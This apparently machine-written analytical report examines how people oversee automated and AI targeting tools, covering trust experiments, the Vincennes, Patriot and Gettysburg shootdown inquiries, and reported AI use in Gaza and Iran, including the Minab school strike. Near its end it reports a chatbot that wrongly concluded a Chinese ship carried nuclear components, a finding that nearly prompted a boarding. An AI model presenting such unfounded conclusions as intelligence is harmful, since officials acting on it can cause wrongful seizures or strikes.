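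Neither Shereshevsky's summary nor the abstract mentions recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, to find out which they would defer to more. If the experiments included no deliberately wrong recommendations, they measured people's preference for a source but could not show how often people catch a faulty nomination, or whether the machine nominations that participants rejected deserved approval.

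People who prefer human sources can also rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. Suppose an officer approves 95 per cent of nominations from colleagues and 90 per cent of those from a machine, without opening the file in either case. Comparing the two rates would show algorithm aversion, yet the officer would still be approving most of the machine's nominations unread. To detect this, a researcher needs to know how many nominations people approved in total and what they looked at before approving them, as well as the difference between the sources.

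The larger gap for strikes with high collateral damage could arise even if people trust the machine just as much when more lives are at risk. Suppose an officer believes that colleagues' nominations are right 90 per cent of the time and the machine's 85 per cent. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the officer should approve any nomination that is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, which includes both. If more civilians live nearby and a wrongful strike is eight times as bad, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent, and only the colleague's nomination passes, even though the officer trusts the machine as much as before.

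Preferring an intelligence officer's advice to a machine's is not necessarily irrational. The officer can answer questions, may know things that are not in the file and can get into trouble for a careless nomination. Someone who has had good experience of such officers and knows little about the software has a reason to trust the officers more. This preference should be called "algorithm aversion" only if the machine's advice was good enough to deserve the same weight.

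The second experiment fits this interpretation, because a person who can examine the evidence has less need to judge its source. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, a weak source, participants in that experiment saw three points of source data with each proposed strike. But a smaller gap between sources does not show that decisions improved. If extra detail leads people to approve more of a machine's nominations, they may also approve more of its mistakes. In Dzindolet's study using photographs of Fort Sill, explaining the aid's errors made students rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

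According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, two approvers could treat the same file differently whatever its source, and an army that considered only their attitudes to AI would miss this.

Another reader wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. In an experiment, participants can safely refuse a strike because no real launcher will escape and no commander is waiting for an answer. In service, the pressure to approve could narrow or reverse the gap between human and machine nominations.

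Shereshevsky reasonably objects that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without evidence from targeting decisions, that people will defer to AI recommendations about targets. His study is a good reason to drop that assumption, but it does not justify assuming instead that soldiers will resist bad recommendations.

The West Point study also compared human and machine advisers, with a different result. Cadets changed their answers about equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 per cent of the time). They were identifying aircraft, a narrow task for which software seems well suited, and could usually check the answer themselves. Approving a strike also requires judging whether the target is worth the deaths of people nearby. A soldier might reasonably accept software's advice on identifying aircraft but want a colleague's advice on approving a strike.

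### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers decide which systems an army adopts and how it uses them, so their opinions matter even if they never operate the systems themselves. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had served for decades.

Lushenko used a *conjoint* survey, which asks people to rate descriptions that vary in several features at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans had and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently,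 he could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

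Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. It made little difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether an ally or an adversary also used it. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between a person and a machine, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

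Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, but the officers seem also to have been rating whether they approved of it. One officer wrote of distrusting any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers. Such a system might do exactly what its designers promised and still be unacceptable. Similarly, an international regulation may reassure an officer that using the technology is lawful without making its recommendations more accurate.

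Another officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. This could mean that more than 95 per cent of strikes should hit a genuine target, or that the system should classify more than 95 per cent of all objects correctly. The first standard is far stricter when real targets are rare.

The officers' trust was moderate, averaging around 0.65 for several versions of the technology, equivalent to about 3.6 on the original five-point scale. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary that appears to discuss the same survey, Lushenko (2024) says that service members question the merits of working with AI. Such doubts are compatible with average trust above the midpoint of the scale. One officer in the survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the future.

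The survey did not ask officers to act on an AI's advice, and what people say about AI may not reliably predict how they use it. West Point cadets were more worried than the young civilians about AI's dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than humans. Yet their average score on a general index of trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 versus 0.59), because they were more excited about its benefits. In the statistical model, scores on this index did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. Ranes and colleagues found a similar disconnect among army aviators.

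Lushenko acknowledges that some of the descriptions were unrealistic and that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis. He presents the results as evidence about decisions at the highest level of war, but the officers rated a technology in use by the Army, with stated figures for deaths and soldiers saved. An adviser in a war room would have neither figure when an AI first proposed a plan. The survey is better evidence about the kinds of system officers would support than about how they would treat a particular recommendation.

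### Why the findings differ

The four headlines answer different questions.

| Study | What it compared | Advice known to be wrong | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | Half of the advice | Switching to the adviser's answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect and no labels | Half of the labels | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
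| *Black Box Warfare* | Human and AI intelligence | None mentioned in the abstract or summary | Approval of strikes |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of AI systems | No advice to follow | Stated trust |

A single officer could produce all four results. She identifies aircraft well, so a wrong message rarely changes her mind. She ignores labels when she can see the person. She prefers a colleague's advice to a machine's before approving a strike that may kill civilians, and she tells a survey that she trusts precise systems under human control. She could still approve a faulty nomination at the end of a long shift, when the software has been right for weeks and the file contains no obvious sign of the mistake.

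The earlier experiments on attention found the most trouble in conditions like these, when a machine performed steadily and people had other work to do. The two cadet studies used advice that was wrong half the time and gave participants a single task, so their results do not rule out serious complacency among the same people after a month with a good system. The Israeli replica was much more like a real targeting system, but it did not reproduce the effects of months of experience with one.

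The four groups also had different jobs. A cadet has not yet commanded a unit, and a student at a war college may no longer review individual targets. The analysts and junior officers who do that work could be more or less sceptical than cadets, depending on whether they have seen the software fail or succeed. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

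A better test of oversight would have working analysts use a realistic replica of the software for several full shifts. The software would be right about 95 per cent of the time, with some errors visible in the file and others detectable only from another source. Researchers would randomly attribute the same nominations to the software or to an intelligence officer, include targets that the software had missed, and record which files the analysts opened. If analysts rejected more of the faulty nominations when they were attributed to the software, but no more of the sound ones, their suspicion of AI would be useful. If they rejected more of both, suspicion would only have made them more reluctant to strike.

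## Accident investigations: what went wrong between crews and automated weapons

Unlike participants in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, crews who believe they are under attack cannot refuse to fire without putting anyone in danger. When such a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators sometimes have recordings of what the equipment showed and can compare them with what people said and remembered. Official investigations followed four shootdowns by American crews. Two involved warships with Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and two involved Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system.

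### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which is reported in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded each aircraft's position, height and speed, as well as which buttons many of the operators pressed.

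The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Start tracking it |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Report a military code and label the aircraft "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer says "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
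| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire; radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | From 16 miles and 11,230 feet to 14 miles and 12,000 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Missiles hit the aircraft |

The crew were wrong about what the aircraft was and about whether it was descending. Only the first mistake began with a misleading signal.

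*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The airliner replied throughout its flight in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He was using a separate device that received replies from one area at a time. According to Fogarty's analysis, he set it on the aircraft at take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The area did not move with the aircraft, so the device kept receiving replies from Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, because atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. Aegis never recorded a Mode II code from the airliner.

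The supervisor also checked a timetable, but the airliner was late. The report lists ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, although repeated flight numbers suggest only six take-offs. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, and Iranian fighters had flown nearly two a day earlier in June. On an ordinary day, a departing aircraft was therefore about twice as likely to be an airliner as a fighter. But this was not an ordinary day, and eleven Iranian fighters had scrambled from the same airfield during a naval battle in April.

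The operator who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed its altitude rising, so a faulty signal does not explain the report. Other crew members were reading the altitude correctly, since their radio warnings to the aircraft gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. A listener could easily take "twelve, eleven, ten" to mean thousands of feet. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The large display that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. The TADMUS display of an aircraft's recent movements later addressed this weakness.

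The captain was mostly watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who relied on the operator. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, noted that the adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of his colleagues. He trusted them because they had been reliable, much as operators come to trust a machine.

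Kahn and colleagues cite this case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. The Department of Defense report does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Task-force orders were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis correctly tracked a climbing aircraft and its Mode III code, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. They contradicted accurate data, but Aegis had given them no identification to reject. Fogarty did conclude that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data.

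Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, in which case a glance at a console might have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the reports were unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because they began only 20 to 30 seconds before he made it and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. In Crowe's view, the captain had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label, unless something proved it harmless. If Crowe is right, even accurate reports might not have saved the airliner, because the captain's criterion for firing was so low that an unidentified aircraft on that course met it.

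Other people with much the same data reached a different conclusion. A witness from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled judging that the aircraft was no threat to the Sides, partly because it was not emitting fighter radar signals. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards it.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how the battery's crew acted on the system's mistake. Patriot had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried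 the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide.

The software classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched those criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

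The crew checked for an IFF reply rather than blindly accepting the software's classification, but the check could add little because the lack of a reply was already one of the software's reasons for calling the Tornado a missile. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that a person brings separate evidence, whereas this crew repeated the software's own test. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

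The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider airspace picture available elsewhere, which might have shown the Tornado to be friendly. The Ministry of Defence summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the software fired by itself.

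Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not those specific to Iraq, and it had not focused on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched. If this account is right, the crew effectively had only a veto and did not realise they needed to use it.

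A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot was too autonomous and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force's remark that the problem was "not exactly a surprise".

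Giving troops a greater role in the decision to fire might have saved the F/A-18, if Scharre is right that nobody made that decision. It is a less convincing remedy for the Tornado, because people did decide to fire, and they needed evidence that the software did not have.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that a team from the Army Research Laboratory also began investigating in early 2004, at the request of Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery. Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation". These were his suspicions when he requested the work, not independent findings. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security. Scharre's preface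 to the report attributes the shootdowns to a mixture of human and machine failures. The British findings fit that explanation better than one of simple inattention, since the crew that shot down the Tornado was watching its screen and doing what the Army had taught it.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The ships were in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking vessels with missiles and drones. The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the causes as a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures.

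The equipment fault was in the ship's IFF system, which should have marked the returning fighters as friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed in the ship's combat information centre while the fighters were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the fault. The fighters appeared on the operators' screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. The crew's ignorance of the fault may have done as much harm as the fault itself, because operators who know that their IFF is unreliable have no reason to be alarmed just because an aircraft fails to identify itself.

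Training affected how well people could correct one another. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. According to an account reposted by Ubirata Online, which is weak evidence on its own, the investigation found that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

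The evidence on fatigue is less specific. The Gettysburg report was one of four on accidents during the same deployment. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, investigators found that crews across the group often worked long shifts on little sleep, while the report on the shootdown concentrates on the cruiser's own watch team. Tiredness may have contributed, but a finding about the whole group does not show that the people who fired were too tired to do their jobs. Officials repeatedly said all four accidents were preventable despite the pressure of operations, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

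### When no answer looks hostile

The Vincennes crew contradicted correct data about the airliner's altitude, but the F-14 label began with a misleading reading. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg crew that shot down a fighter also acted on wrong or missing data. In all three cases, people took an aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile, when the silence had an innocent cause.

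The more reliably friendly aircraft answer an IFF query, the more strongly a missing reply suggests that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly aircraft reply and only 5 per cent of hostile ones do. A hostile aircraft is then 19 times as likely as a friendly one to give no reply. If the equipment is broken and no replies get through, silence is equally likely from both and is not evidence either way. The operator sees the same blank on the screen whether or not the equipment is working.

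The Vincennes got no reply to its radio warnings, but this was weak evidence that the aircraft was attacking. The ship broadcast some warnings on a military distress frequency, although the task force's briefing had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. It broadcast others on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to be listening. Fogarty also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. A pilot who heard a warning to an "unknown aircraft" at a certain speed and course would have had to work out that it meant him. Crowe nevertheless called the failure to monitor the civilian frequency and respond "significantly negligent", but that judgment concerns the pilot's duty and does not make his silence stronger evidence of an attack.

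These cases are hard to class as too much or too little trust in machines. The Tornado shootdown is the closest to automation bias, because the Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, but they also followed their training and carried out the check available to them. The Gettysburg's operators seem to have treated a missing friendly label as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, because nobody had told them that the equipment was faulty. On the Vincennes, the most damaging misplaced trust may have been in a colleague.

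### Army and Navy doctrine

In 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared Patriot with Aegis to show how organisations can use the same technology differently. It concludes that choices about procedures, doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias, and that accidents can still happen even when an organisation succeeds in reducing the bias.

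The British inquiry supports the first conclusion, since the Army taught crews to trust Patriot and fire early. On the Vincennes, by contrast, standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons, and the captain held fire at 20 miles although headquarters had agreed he could shoot. This protected the airliner from a hasty launch, but it made the airliner's safety depend on what people told the captain.

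The way he had organised his team made those reports less reliable. For operations in the Gulf, he had made one officer responsible for the air defence of the whole force, the air defence of the ship, and radio reports to headquarters. The officer who normally coordinated the ship's air defence became largely a console operator. Fogarty found that the combined duties made the officer who held them less able to assess the aircraft independently, and Crist thought the arrangement had removed a double check. Keeping a person in charge therefore did not ensure that anyone had time to check what that person was told.

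The reports cover too few accidents, and the crews' jobs differed too much, to show whether the Navy's doctrine is safer than the Army's. The Patriot crew had about a minute and were watching for missiles. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and was fighting a surface battle. The crew of the Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, made a mistake much like the Patriot crew's.

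*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes such accidents to a disconnect between the people who build military software and those who use it. One of its examples is an earlier failure of the Patriot system, which tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Two faults in the Vincennes's equipment fit this explanation: an IFF device that did not follow the aircraft its user had selected, and a main display that did not show altitude. Crowe recommended work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But better software would not have supplied the radio equipment missing in Kuwait or ensured that the Gettysburg's new watch knew its IFF was broken. Those failures were organisational,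 as CSET's account would suggest.

### Hindsight, missing cases and blame

Readers of these reports already know that the aircraft was harmless. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told the outcome rated it as more predictable than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The same effect makes "possible COMAIR" look like the remark that should have stopped the captain, though at the time it was one remark among intelligence warnings, a reported military code and gunfire. The witness on the Sides also described his judgment after learning that it was right.

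Memory is unreliable in other ways. One supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Early official statements repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal air corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower. Without the tapes, the official record might have said that the crew reacted to a diving aircraft.

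Accident reports also leave out the occasions when people prevented a mistake. If crews catch 50 wrong labels for every one they follow, only the one they follow leads to an inquiry. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. On those figures, two of the 11 shootdowns were mistakes, about 18 per cent, but this rate is misleading because it omits every friendly aircraft that flew past a battery safely. A better count would also include missiles that crews failed to engage, because a more cautious crew might have spared the two friendly aircraft but let a missile through.

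The Vincennes report records that American ships in the task force challenged 150 aircraft in the month to 2 July 1988, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two commercial ones. None of the challenges seems to have ended in a shootdown, so crews regularly faced approaching military aircraft without firing. But the report does not record how many of the aircraft came as close as Flight 655, how many crews initially misidentified the aircraft, or why they held fire.

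Investigators may also have an interest in where the blame falls. Fogarty served on the staff of US Central Command, and its commander, Crist, appointed him to investigate a ship under that command. His position did not stop him from publishing awkward facts. His report criticizes the crew in places and contradicts the Pentagon's first account, but its conclusions about blame were gentler. Fogarty found no negligence and said that Iran shared the responsibility, while Crowe gave Iran the principal share. A memorandum in the Department of Defense file directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure that one officer had received. Blame moved to Iran, whereas Elish's argument would predict that it would fall on the nearest human.

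The two official accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ in a similar way. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Most of the others concerned Patriot, its crew's training or the rules for using it, though the board also criticised the instructions given to aircrew about flying without IFF. Both accounts would lead an air force to fix its transponders, but only the British one would also lead an army to change what it teaches the people who decide whether to fire.

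## Reports from AI-supported operations, 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about how armies used AI to choose targets in Gaza and Iran comes from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists, and armies and companies dispute parts of it. No army has published a record comparable to the data tapes that allowed the Vincennes inquiry to correct the crew's memories.

### Lavender in Gaza

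The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the investigation's further claims that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and did so despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

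The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Its rules could require this even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on a target. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection and may not be typical, and no log of approval times is public.

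Checking a target's sex catches a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man who has the same name as a fighter or now has the fighter's old phone. According to Abraham's sources, the army stopped requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence after it checked several hundred marked people and found the software about 90 per cent accurate. If so, officers who approved quickly were following policy, and their speed is poor evidence of how much they trusted the software. The policy could also explain why Israeli personnel were wary of AI in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments but approved the software's nominations in Gaza.

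Commanders also set the score a person needed for Lavender to mark them. Abraham's sources said that when commanders lowered this threshold, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another. In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring people are civilians, and so are 200 of the next 500. Lowering the threshold to include those 500 people raises the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, even though the software and the officers stay the same.

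Later reporting put more weight on commanders' decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had kept to the law. Officers who spent longer reviewing each file would not have changed this limit or Lavender's threshold for who becomes a target.

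### Maven in the war with Iran

The fullest account of Maven's use in Iran is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Palantir's Maven system combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders and their staff. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said staff needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

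Accounts differ on how much of the target selection Maven did. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven generated and prioritised targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Both accounts can be right if "select" means making the final decision, but a commander who reads only the top of a ranked list is choosing among the targets the software ranked highest.

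Published figures don't establish how many targets the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Other accounts give about the same figure for targets struck, so The Decoder's figure is weak evidence of how many were proposed. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson wrote that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from nominating a target to showing it on a map.

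None of these figures measures accuracy. The closest thing to a public test is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars. It reported that civilian harm increased when Maven was introduced and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting. These findings weaken the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they do not show that the software caused the rise in harm. The Trump administration had also relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, shortly before the Pentagon set up Project Maven.

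### The school in Minab

The elementary school in Minab was one of the first day's targets. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The published official findings come from United Nations investigators, who said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

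The Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike began in March. By July the department had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the Secretary intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. A House bill would require the department to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, but it sets no deadline for the investigation itself.

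According to several accounts, the intelligence was out of date. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN in March that Centcom had based its coordinates on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's sources said that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected its classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. These faults would also have misled people working without AI.

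There is less evidence about AI's role. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign had already blamed humans in March, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. NDTV's headline, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, goes further than this evidence supports.

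These accounts are partly compatible. If staff assumed that Maven checked the age of its sources and it did not, the software could have worked as built while people relied on it too much. They would have made an error of omission, taking an uninformative silence as reassurance, whereas the crews in the shootdowns took one as a sign of danger. If 10 files in 1,000 are out of date, a tool that catches nine of them leaves one among the unflagged files, while a tool that never checks for old data leaves all ten. The unflagged files look the same on screen in both cases.

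| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The site had been a separate, functioning school for years | Commercial satellite images, the school's website | Open to public checking |
| The targeting database still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials, in accounts that agree | Well supported, but the Pentagon has not published its findings |
| Maven processed the site and it emerged as a recommended target | People involved in the investigation | Reported by Bloomberg, with no published record |
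| Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | The same officials | Reported, with no explanation of why |
| That expectation led someone to skip a check on this building | No direct account | Inference |
| The school would have escaped attack without AI | No direct account | Speculation |

Other safeguards may also have been missing. Bloomberg's sources said that Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from it reviewed the site. It is unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional US military procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reported. AI may have contributed indirectly by helping to assemble so many targets so quickly, but the administration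 ordered an overwhelming assault.

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag anomalies, but it cannot correct the authoritative databases. The additions suggest that Maven previously lacked these checks or performed them poorly. If so, the staff's earlier expectation was wrong.

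### A chatbot's conclusion in an ordinary report

In the Minab case, the staff knew that they were using Maven, but in another incident that spring, people acted on an AI's conclusion apparently without knowing where it came from. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes what happened.

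An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and began preparing to board the ship, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

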